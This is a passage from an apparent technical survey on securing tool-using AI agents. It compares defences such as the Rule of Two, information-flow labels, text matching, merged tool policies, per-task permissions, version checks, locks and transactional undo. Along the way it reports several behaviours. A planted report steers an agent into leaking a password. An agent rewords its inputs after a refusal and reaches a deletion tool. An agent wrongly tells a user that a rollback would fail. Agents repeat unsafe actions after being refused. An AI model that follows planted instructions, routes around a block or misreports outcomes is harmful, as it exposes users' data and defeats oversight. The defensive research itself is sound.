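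Backups help only if someone uses them. As Vanlightly points out in a post on recovering from such errors, Lemkin got his data back because he tried the rollback even though the agent had told him it would fail. A user who trusted the agent might not have tried it. Backups also cannot reverse a disclosure. Hugging Face could replace the credentials that the agents had found, but it could not undo the copying of its private code.

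## Which defences limit what a chain of tools can do?

The warnings that Li, He and colleagues added to the system prompt left every decision to the model. A stronger defence moves some of those decisions into ordinary software, which applies the same rule even when planted text has misled the model. Some of these defences forbid certain combinations of tools, some track data from one call to the next, and others limit the whole set or sequence of calls.

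Three failures of the maintenance agent are useful for testing these defences. The agent might publish the database password by accident, publish it by following instructions in a planted report, or delete both the database export and its backup.

### Removing one of three properties

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. These match the three roles that Zhao and colleagues counted in their census. Vendors have usually fixed such leaks by blocking the channel that let data out of their own product, but no vendor controls the mix of tools that a user assembles from several MCP servers. Willison concludes that these users can stay safe only by avoiding the full combination. Filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks are not enough, because attackers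 can keep trying.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within a session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should approve its actions. The rule is broader than Willison's warning because it also covers changes such as deleting a file. The maintenance agent has all three properties, so its operator would have to remove one.

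| Property removed | What the agent gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Reports from the public | It quotes the password while answering a staff member's report, or deletes the last copy of the data |
| Sensitive systems and private data | All three file tools, so it cannot diagnose the failed import | A planted report makes it post false information in the project's name |
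| Changing state and communicating | Posting, writing and deleting without approval | A planted report misleads the maintainer through the agent's answer, or the maintainer approves a harmful draft |

The rule does not prevent the accidental leak in the first case because it is aimed at prompt injection. Meta says that following it is not enough to prevent agents' own mistakes. In a comment about his post *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that it is misleading to call the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state safe, because it can do harm even without private data. The false comments in the second case are an example of this harm.

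The rule gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model. If an agent has no way to reach private data, no planted text can make the agent leak it. But the operator has to classify the tools correctly, which is harder than it looks. A tool meant only to fetch web pages can also send data out, because the address it requests can contain private text. Meta therefore suggests that a travel assistant visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones the agent has constructed.

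An agent may also change its properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, it starts with internet access and permanently loses the ability to communicate once it opens internal systems. The maintenance agent could answer public reports until its first call to read_file, when the harness would remove post_comment. A new session could have post_comment again because its context is empty, but the operator would have to treat any notes saved from the earlier session as private data, since they might contain the password.

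Neither Willison nor Meta reports a test of how much useful work agents can still do under these restrictions.

### How labels follow data through a session

Provenance labels let the harness block only particular calls, so the agent keeps all its tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels everything the agent reads. Each label records whether the source is trusted and can also list who may read the data.

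When the model reads several items, its output gets a combined label. The output is untrusted if any of the items was, and only people who may read all of them may read it. For instance, if Ann, Ben and Cat may read one file and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both. The labels for report 212 would develop like this:

| Event | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
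|---|---|---|
| The maintainer makes the request | Trusted, for anyone | Trusted, for anyone |
| read_issue returns the report | Untrusted, for anyone | Untrusted, for anyone |
| read_file returns the configuration | Trusted, staff only | Untrusted, staff only |

The agent now proposes a comment, which gets the context's label of untrusted and staff only. Before the call runs, the harness can apply two rules. The reader rule requires

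R ⊆ S

where R is the set of people who can read the destination and S is the set of people who may read the text. Everyone can read the tracker but only staff may read the text, so the harness refuses the call. The trust rule allows an action with consequences only if untrusted data did not influence it, which also rules out this comment.

The two rules prevent different failures. If a staff member had written the report, the context would still be trusted, so only the reader rule would stop the accidental leak. Only the trust rule would stop the agent from deleting a file on the instructions of a planted report, because no private text would move. Neither rule stops the agent from deleting both the export and the backup when a trusted maintainer asks for each deletion.

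The main difficulty is that the labels spread. Once the agent has read a single public report, the trust rule blocks even an ordinary reply to it. The reader rule blocks all public comments after the agent has read a single staff file, even a comment that only thanks the person who reported the fault. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this over-tainting and argues that agents need principled ways to relax labels when it is safe.

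### Hiding data from the model that plans

FIDES limits the spread by keeping some data out of the context. If a tool's result would make the context's label stricter, the harness stores the result and shows the model only a name for it. The model can pass this name to another tool, and the harness then fills in the data and checks its label.

This works well for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, which one fixed sequence of calls can solve whatever the data contains. For example, the model can send a colleague the latest three e-mails without reading them. The maintenance task isn't data-independent, because the agent has to read the report to find out which file to open.

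For such tasks, FIDES has a second model that can read hidden data but has no tools. The planning model sends it a question and limits the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, too little for a planted instruction, so a policy can allow it where it would block free text. The maintenance agent could use this model to check whether the configuration contains an outdated server address, then post a comment saying only that the address needs correcting. The policy would have to allow that one bit of staff data to become public. It should also limit the number of questions, since enough yes-or-no answers could reveal a password.

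CaMeL, another system from 2025, also combines labels with two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) traces this division to a pattern proposed by Willison, in which one model plans and calls tools without directly reading untrusted data, while another reads the data but cannot call tools. CaMeL refines the pattern by having a model generate code.

Costa and colleagues show that tracking labels in this way can enforce explicit secrecy, which requires that the same sequence of operations produce identical public results on any two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets. The sequence itself may still depend on a secret. For example, an agent that comments on report 212 if the configuration names one server, and on report 213 if it names another, reveals which server it is. Preventing this would in effect mean forbidding any public output after the agent has read anything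 private.

The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct and that the user and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover the hostile user in the STAC tests. It also doesn't fully cover the malicious helper tools in XTHP, although the reader rule could keep staff-only text from any helper that the harness treats as an outside destination. *The LLMbda Calculus* argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES offers a sound guarantee for agents that generate and run arbitrary code.

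Labels also have to outlast a session if agents leave data in files or memory. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that keeps labels attached to stored results between requests. With such a system, the saved notes on the failed import would still be staff-only a week later, without the operator having to remember what was in them.

### Looking for copied text

Zhang and colleagues' system, AGATE, records fingerprints of overlapping 12-character stretches of the text an agent reads, instead of labelling the whole context. When a call would send data across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing text with these fingerprints. After reading the configuration file, the maintenance agent could still thank someone for a report, but the harness could refuse a comment that quoted the line with the password, because it would match the file.

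AGATE checks authority separately. A person's approval covers one tool with one exact set of inputs, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. The approval has to come from the harness, so an approval written in a document has no effect. In one scenario, a planted memory file contained a claim that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. The operator had not authorised the refund tool in advance, and AGATE recorded a refusal when the agent tried to use it.

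Text matching fails when the model rewords what it has read. In one test, AGATE refused a call because it contained registered text. The agent then rewrote the inputs, and a later call reached a simulated tool for permanently deleting e-mails. FIDES should handle rewording better, because it puts the restricted label on everything the model writes after reading restricted data. These labels also block unrelated text, so a designer has to choose which of the two weaknesses to accept.

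Matching can also block harmless work. AGATE refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight refusals, five involved legitimate reuse of text, two came from files with matching names, and one correctly applied the data rule. An agent can sometimes finish a task after a refusal, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

It is also unclear how many attacks AGATE stops. Agents were tested in 12 scenarios with business tools. In OpenCode, where AGATE could only record calls, agents made the targeted call at least once in every scenario. In DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls, they did so in two. However, only the agents in OpenCode received the instruction that carried the scenario's content into the context, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of blocking. One of the two calls in DeepSeek Harness also did what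 the user had legitimately asked for.

### Merging the policies of all the tools

A harness can also evaluate a set of tools before the agent makes its first call. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) describe the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC) in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*. Each tool has a written security policy, and DSCC merges the policies of all the tools requested for a session by taking the strictest value for each entry.

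| Entry in a tool's policy | Value after merging |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of its data: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted | The highest level of any tool |
| Ban on sending data outside | Applies if any tool has it |
| Parts of the network where it may run | Only those that every tool allows |
| Maximum length of a session | The shortest |
| Setting for each security control: allow, restrict or deny | The strictest |

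The security controls come from SP 800-53, a general catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Schneider and colleagues developed the method for merging them across an agent's tools.

DSCC has to merge the whole set at once, because checking pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone is common to all three.

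In DSCC's default mode, every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session. If the maintenance agent's file tools are Confidential and its tracker tools are Public, DSCC refuses to start the session. An alternative, taint mode, drops this requirement, but DSCC still refuses because the session combines Confidential data with a tool that sends data out. An operator using taint mode could run the diagnosis in a session without post_comment and have a person write the reply. The agent itself could not publish the password, but it would no longer do the whole job. It could also still delete both copies of the database, because all the file tools have the same classification.

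Adding a tool can never loosen the merged policy, since each entry can only stay the same or become stricter. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a reviewer can concentrate on the new tool without auditing the whole chain again. That seems too optimistic, because a new tool can give the agent more ways to cause harm even when the merged policy stays the same. For example, if a session already has read_file and write_file, adding delete_file with the same policy leaves the merged policy unchanged but lets the agent remove data.

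While the agent works, DSCC also tracks the sensitivity of the data it opens. If the agent reads Confidential data that must stay inside the organisation and then tries to send something out, DSCC ends the session. In the paper's example, an agent queries product prices, then salaries, and then tries to upload a file. But DSCC's initial check should have rejected this session, because it combines a Confidential database tool with an outbound upload tool. If DSCC applies the initial check as written, the later check matters mainly when a tool opens data more sensitive than its policy declares.

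The researchers tested every combination of 16 policies, which together covered 32 tools.

| Mode | Pairs of policies blocked | Triples of policies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Taint | 42.5% | 60.5% |

These figures count blocked combinations, not attacks stopped or useful tasks lost. They also depend on how the catalogue classifies its tools, as Schneider and colleagues note. The e-mail policy conflicts with every other policy in both modes. An agent using this catalogue therefore could not read a company document and e-mail a summary to a colleague, which is a common use for agents.

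The researchers accept some unnecessary blocking because an operator can notice it and correct the policy, whereas a leak can't be undone. This is a good argument for refusing doubtful cases, but frequent refusals give people a reason to weaken the policies. Schneider and colleagues expect tool developers to prefer the most permissive policy that lets their tool run. They recommend that a central security team set minimum classifications and that developers write the rest.

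### Permissions for one task

DSCC applies the same merged policy whatever the user asks for, but a harness can also limit an agent to the calls its current task needs. Like Surapani and colleagues, OpenAI says in its guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid credential is not enough to authorise an action. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) apply this idea with rules about individual tool calls and their inputs. The harness blocks any call that no rule allows.

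A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The harness accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing new. A program called a solver checks this exactly, so the decision doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval.

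For report 212, the initial policy might allow only read_issue with that report number. After reading the report, the agent would need approval to open the configuration file and post a reply. If the policy then allowed any text in a comment on report 212, Progent would not stop the agent from publishing the password, because the rule controls only where the comment goes, not where its text came from. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Progent should be more useful against the GitHub attack, because the task of looking through public issues did not require access to private repositories.

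On the maintenance task, DSCC prevents the leak by blocking the set of tools, while Progent lets the agent do the job but can miss the leak. Progent can also restore permissions during a task if someone approves them, whereas DSCC can only become stricter for the rest of a session.

Both defences depend on someone writing suitable policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees rely on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Having a model write the rules saves work, but the solver can show only that a new policy allows no more than the old one, not whether the old one was already too broad.

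### What do the test results show?

FIDES and Progent were both tested on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks that Lilienthal and Hong adapted for their TOCTOU tests. Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on ASB, which covers ten kinds of agent. *APPA* (2026) reports results for another label-tracking system, which can handle tools with only partial labels.

| System | Successful attacks | Useful work |
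|---|---|---|
| FIDES | None on AgentDojo, with suitable policies | 8% more tasks completed than by a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1 |
| Progent | On AgentDojo, 1.0% with Progent and 39.9% without it; on ASB, 3.9% and 70.3% | Maintained on both, according to Shi and colleagues |
| APPA | None observed in 1,320 protected runs | 64.2% to 91% |

The FIDES result mostly follows from its design. If the policy forbids a call and the harness enforces the policy, the call can't succeed, however persuasive the planted text is. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, practical attacks worked on every agent design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding data was not enough by itself.

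The gains of 8% and 16% come from comparing FIDES with a basic agent under enforced policies, so they don't measure how many tasks an agent loses by adopting the policies. With the checks off, hiding data and querying it through a second model reduced useful work by 6.3% compared with the basic agent. Each question to the second model also adds a model call.

Progent's low attack success rates come mostly from the rules that GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o's initial policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. Progent also formally guarantees that permissions cannot grow without approval, but this contributed little in the main tests because the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The result is encouraging for users who don't read approval requests, but a different model or a better attack could change it.

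APPA could still have a small failure rate. If the 1,320 runs were independent, attacks could have a true success rate of about 0.2% and still never succeed in the test. The result also applies only to the policies and attacks tested. An attacker who finds a missing label or an overly broad rule could succeed every time.

### Effects outside the harness and approvals by habit

All of these defences depend on what the harness can observe and block. The OpenCode connection in the AGATE tests could record a call but not stop it. In an earlier OpenClaw deployment, Zhang and colleagues found an effect that appeared about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, with no corresponding record. A tool that starts a background program can cause this kind of delay, and the harness may check the original command but miss what the program does later. A sandbox around the program can limit such effects even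 when the harness does not detect them.

Restricting one tool may also shift attacks to others. After the operators of an OpenClaw deployment restricted the tool for running commands, attack chains that took effect through reading tools rose from three to eight. The researchers did not run matched tests before and after the change, so this is only weak evidence that the restriction caused the increase.

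Many of these systems ask a person to decide when the rules don't permit an action. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, which seems manageable. AGATE could produce more requests because its approvals are narrower, and a change to the recipient or another input requires a new approval. *APPA* warns that mandatory approvals cause fatigue. Some software is moving towards asking less often. According to Willison, Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans.

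*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* describes research on predicting users' decisions so that the agent can ask for approval less often. If those users have been approving requests by habit, the predictions will probably reproduce the habit. Using labels to make the remaining requests more informative may work better. A maintainer who sees only the text of a proposed comment might miss the password, but a notice that the comment contains text from a staff-only file would give them a specific reason to look.

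Even careful approval would not reliably stop the deletion of both the export and its backup, because the maintainer may believe that another copy still exists. Costa and colleagues note that a harness could record all of an agent's actions and apply rules to the whole sequence. One such rule could forbid deleting the backup once the export is gone. Someone would have to think of the rule in advance, and it would not help if the scheduled clean-up program had already removed the backup and the harness had no record of it.

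## Which defences keep the agent's picture of the state correct?

To prevent failures like the loss of the database export, the harness has to refresh the agent's information, make a call fail when that information is out of date, or keep a way to undo the call. Controls on tools and data flows would not have saved the export after the clean-up program removed its backup.

### Looking again before acting

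The simplest measure is to repeat a reading just before the call that depends on it. The maintenance agent would call read_file on the backup again, then immediately call delete_file on the export. This is worth doing if

qL > c

where q is the probability that the fact has changed since the last reading, L is the loss from acting on the wrong value, and c is the cost of the extra call. In the earlier model of random changes, a fact that changes every eight hours on average has a 6% chance of being stale after 30 minutes. If losing the export would cost eight hours of work, the expected loss is about 29 minutes, and another call takes only seconds. If the deletion follows five seconds after the second reading, the chance of a change in between is about 0.02%.

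Choosing what to check is harder when an agent relies on many facts and can check only a few. Song and Cai (2026) studied this problem in *Ask the World Before Acting* with EnvProbe, a method for choosing which fact to check. Their agent keeps a table of facts, such as whether a tool is loaded or where an object is. It can make at most seven checks, each of which gets the current value of one fact from the environment and uses one of the 30 steps in a typical task.

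EnvProbe gives each fact four scores between 0 and 1: its importance to the task, whether the next action depends on it, how long ago the agent thinks it last checked, and how unsure the agent says it is. The agent checks the fact with the highest total if that total is at least 1.5.

Song and Cai used GPT-4o mini as the agent and compared EnvProbe with never checking, checking at random, checking periodically, and checking the facts in which the agent reported the least confidence. They also tested a version in which a second model could overrule the scores, and an oracle that was given the wrong facts in advance. They mainly measured the share of facts in the table that were correct at the end.

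| Kind of task | Periodic checks | EnvProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that depend on one another | 31.3% | 43.1% |
| Object locations and routes | 30.3% | 34.1% |
| All tasks | 30.6% | 37.1% |

These results are good evidence that choosing what to check works better than checking on a fixed schedule, but weaker evidence that checking works better than not checking. For agents that never checked, the paper's tables give an accuracy only on the location and route tasks. The labels are ambiguous, so that accuracy is either 35.2% or 38.7%, but both are higher than EnvProbe's 34.1%.

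Checking also left fewer steps for the task. When Song and Cai removed the agent's stated uncertainty from the score, accuracy on the tool tasks rose from 43.1% to 48.8%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Using only importance and dependency gave the highest accuracy, 49.1%, with 15.9% of tasks completed. So it seems better to check what the next action depends on than what the agent reports as uncertain. Checking may interfere less with the task in ordinary software, where a check takes a moment and agents are rarely limited to 30 steps.

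A new reading does not correct conclusions the agent drew from the old one. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) tested a system called Concord on local files that changed while an agent was using them. The agents recovered in all 40 tasks with each model, but Concord does not revise summaries, plans or decisions based on the outdated text. If the maintenance agent has already written "a backup exists" in its notes, rereading the file would leave that note in place.

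### Changing a record only if it is still the same version

A record can change between the agent's reading and its action, even if the reading is very recent. A conditional write prevents this by having the service that holds the record check it and change it in one operation. The service gives each record a version number and raises it with every change. Suppose the agent reads version 7 of a record and asks for a change only if the record is still at version 7. If someone else has changed the record in the meantime, the version no longer matches, so the call fails and the agent has to read the record again.

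Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several checks on sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role, run on a PostgreSQL database. In most trials, another program changed something just before the agent's action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless.

| Check | Unsafe actions carried out | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Actions completed safely |
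|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Read again, then act in a separate step | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Nothing in the database has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record has the same version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Rereading the state did not help here because the researchers placed every change between the second reading and the action. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of actions were unsafe with rereading, compared with up to 66.0% without any check in the busiest tests they describe. Like other ways of shortening the gap between reading and acting, rereading therefore helps mainly against accidental changes.

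Version checks block many safe actions because they treat every change alike. Suppose an agent is about to publish a dataset that has passed validation. An auditor's note and a failed validation would both raise the version from 17 to 18, but only the failed validation is a reason to stop. Checking a condition such as "validation passed and not yet published" instead would let the agent publish after the note but not after the failed validation.

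*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to actions that wait a long time for approval. In the paper's example, an agent proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. The refund is still allowed if the limit falls to £90, but not if it falls to £50 or if another worker has already paid the refund. The paper's system, ATR, records the conditions that justify a pending action and rechecks the ones that a change could affect.

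ATR gave the expected answer in all 210,000 test runs, but these runs repeated only 15 cases. The developers also wrote the conditions themselves, so the test doesn't measure how often people would leave out an important one. When the researchers deleted the link between an action and its one critical fact in 10% of unsafe cases, 9.97% of the unsafe actions went through.

It also matters whether the model or the harness records the version number. In some of the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the model had to copy the number into its call. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different number from the one it had been shown. If a model reads version 17 but writes 18, and a failed validation then raises the record to version 18, the check passes when it should fail. Such errors made 14.7% of Phi-4-mini's decisions unsafe, but none were unsafe when the harness recorded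 the number itself.

An agent may repeat an action after it is refused. Agents that were told only that the version had changed, and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record, repeated the unsafe action after 48.2% of refusals. This fell to 1.6% when the refusal included the failed condition and the current value. All four models in this experiment were small, so larger ones might need less help. After a refusal, STORM, a system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), returns the file's current contents and a list of changes. It then briefly reserves the file for the refused agent so that two agents do not keep invalidating each other's work.

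### Locks

A lock makes other programs wait before they change a record. An agent could lock the backup, check it, delete the export and then release the lock. In the main PostgreSQL test, locking the record prevented every unsafe action and let 89.8% of actions finish safely, more than any of the checks in the table. The competing change waited for the agent's action to finish instead of cancelling it.

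Those locks were very brief because ordinary software did the checking. If a model has to run or a person has to approve the call before the action, the lock must last much longer.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) had four agents work on the same orders with conflicting goals, such as cancelling an order and changing its address. Locking an order only during each tool call barely reduced conflicts, from an average of 4.97 per run to 4.91, because other agents could still change the order while one was planning. Locking it for the whole task prevented every conflict, but the agents waited an average of 112 milliseconds. In a related test with a real model call in the middle of each task, this kind of lock blocked the other agents for about 700 milliseconds at a time.

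Separating the agents' work is not enough to replace locks. In a case from *CoAgent* (2026), one agent repaired a faulty setting on a live service while another created a trial copy of that service. The agents changed different objects, so neither overwrote the other's work. But the second agent had read the setting before the repair and put the faulty version in the copy.

### Repeating a call safely

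Locks and version checks do not help an agent whose payment request times out. The payment may already have gone through, so sending it again may charge the customer twice, but giving up may leave the payment unmade.

An idempotency key prevents duplicate payments when the service supports it. The harness attaches the key, a unique string, to the payment request. If it has to repeat the request, it sends the same key, and the service returns the original result without paying again. The harness should store the key because a model that writes a new call might generate a new key, which the service would treat as a new payment.

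The service has to keep a record of the keys it has received. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that agent-side software cannot make up for a missing record at the service, however carefully it stores its own requests. The key also identifies only repeats of the same request. If another worker has already refunded a customer under a different key, the service will not recognise the agent's refund as a duplicate. Preventing the second refund requires a condition such as "this order has not been refunded".

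### Undoing a group of calls

Some tasks need several changes that make sense only together. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation e-mail. If the flight booking fails, the traveller does not want the hotel. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. A single database can carry out a transaction by keeping the changes provisional until the program commits them, but the agent's bookings are with three companies.

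One substitute is a compensating step, a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as cancelling the hotel booking. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that do this. SagaLLM has a language model prepare the compensating steps when it builds the workflow, then runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS saves the state before each group of actions and has an "undo agent" work backwards through a list of completed actions.

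A compensating step can itself fail. The hotel might refuse to cancel, or the agent might have permission to book but not to cancel. If a model wrote the step, it could also be wrong.

Another approach, used in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), is to keep an agent's local changes in a separate copy and hold its messages in an outbox until the task ends. The harness then checks the changes and messages together, and either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both. Undoing local changes took a median of about four milliseconds.

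Chen and colleagues also ran 45 risky workflows. Without protection, all 45 broke a rule. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. This result is better evidence about harmful chains than about stale state, because the paper's leading example is a secret that ends up in a chat message. *CoAgent* also notes that making a working copy is impossible for many live systems, including production databases. And the original can change while the agent works on a copy.

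The Atomix system combines these methods. It carries out reversible actions immediately and prepares to undo them, but holds back irreversible ones until the whole group can commit. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on tasks that should have been abandoned before the agent sent an e-mail:

| Method | E-mails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating steps | 400 |
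| Restoring a saved state and repeating the calls | 200 |
| Atomix with the e-mail tool classified incorrectly | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Two other methods that hold back e-mails also scored zero, so holding them back seems to matter more than the rest of Atomix's design. The incorrect classification shows how much depends on the person who describes each tool.

Atomix had a smaller advantage when calls failed at random. With GPT-4.1 on simulated shop tasks, where each call had a 30% chance of a fault, agents using Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Restoring a saved state did about as well, with 16, while the other methods finished at most 7% of their tasks cleanly.

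### Why can't the harness take back an e-mail or a payment?

Restoring an earlier state works only on systems that the harness controls. Once an e-mail arrives, a copy is on someone else's server, and the recipient may have read it. The agent can send a correction, but this doesn't remove the first e-mail. Similarly, a refund is a new payment, which may incur a fee and arrive after the customer has missed a bill. If the money went to a thief, it may be impossible to recover.

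Holding back an e-mail avoids this problem, and Atomix reports the message to the agent as queued. But an agent that needs a reply before its next step would have to commit first, and could then no longer cancel the e-mail.

Independent services could in principle share a transaction using two-phase commit. A coordinator first asks every service to prepare its change and promise that it can complete it. If all of them agree, the coordinator tells them to go ahead; otherwise, it tells them to cancel. Until the second message arrives, each service has to keep its change ready and often has to lock the record so that other customers can't use it. An airline has little reason to hold a seat this way for a stranger's agent, especially if the agent might crash before sending the second message.

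According to Mohammadi and colleagues, ordinary web services, mail servers and file systems do not offer the operations this would require. Atomix therefore sends held-back messages one after another. If the first goes out and the second keeps failing, the group stays half finished, and Atomix can only stop and report which part went through.

### Fingerprints of tool definitions

Tools can also change, as in the attacks that replace a tool after the user has approved it. To detect this, the harness can calculate a fingerprint of the tool's name, description and input specification when the user approves it. A fingerprint is a short string that changes if even one character of that text changes. The harness calculates it again before later calls, and if it differs, the harness blocks the tool, shows the user what changed and asks for approval again.

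According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), MCP has no built-in way to pin a tool description to one version. *ETDI* (2025) reports that harnesses typically did not recheck a tool's full definition after approval. Shen and colleagues found in March 2026 that harnesses still did not alert users to changes. Operators can add a check with separate software such as MCP-Scan, which *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes as enforcing a list of trusted definitions.

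A matching fingerprint shows only that the description is unchanged; the server behind it may still have changed. Shen and colleagues note that the supplier can alter the server's code, send its traffic to a different address, or install a malicious version of a software component it depends on. An honest supplier can also cause drift by changing the server without changing the description, as with the reversed priority scale.

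*Beyond the Protocol* (2025) proposes that suppliers sign their tool descriptions and code. A signature lets the harness detect changes made by anyone other than the supplier, but a malicious supplier can sign malicious code. If the server runs on the user's computer, the harness can fingerprint the program as well as the description. It can't fingerprint the program on a remote server, so the operator still has to limit what data a remote tool receives.

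### Would these defences have saved the export?

In the backup example, the defences would have had these effects:

| Defence | Effect |
|---|---|
| Read the backup again just before the deletion | Prevents the loss unless the backup disappears in the last few seconds |
| Version check on the export | None, because nobody has changed the export |
| Check on the backup and deletion of the export in one operation | Prevents this deletion, if one system holds both files |
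| Lock on the backup | Prevents the loss only until the agent releases the lock |
| Idempotency key | None, because the agent sends the deletion only once |
| Recoverable deletion | Allows someone to restore the export |
| Fingerprint of delete_file | None, because the tool has not changed |

The version check doesn't prevent the deletion because it covers only the export, the file the agent is changing, and the important fact is whether the backup still exists. If the export was at version 7 when the agent read it, it is still at version 7 after the clean-up program removes the backup, so the conditional deletion succeeds.

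Lyu and colleagues showed the same problem with refunds. After the agent's check, they lowered the refund limit, which was stored separately from the order. A version check on the order alone let through all 100 refunds that were no longer allowed. When the operation also checked the version of the limit, it rejected all 100.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar failure with a file that an agent may delete only if no other program refers to it. The references were in a separate table, so a new reference did not change the file's version. Making the deletion command search for references worked when the other program had already saved its reference, but failed in all 100 trials in which that program was still saving it when the deletion began. Making both programs take the same lock before checking fixed the problem and raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

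For the backup, this means that both the agent and the clean-up program need to take the lock and check that another copy exists before deleting anything. If only the agent checks, it can delete the export while the backup exists and release the lock, and the clean-up program can then remove the backup a minute later. The data would be gone even though the agent's information was correct throughout.

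If a different company holds the backup, the two deletions probably cannot share a lock. If that company offers a way to protect the backup from deletion for a fixed period, the agent could request it and delete the export only after receiving confirmation. The protection would have to last as long as anyone might need the data.

Recoverable deletion is the most forgiving choice because it works even if nobody checked the backup. The delete_file tool could move the export to a holding folder for 30 days instead of erasing it. However, the maintainer wanted to free disk space, which a holding folder on the same disk would not do. Moving the file to cheaper storage would solve that, as long as the clean-up program does not also delete old files there.
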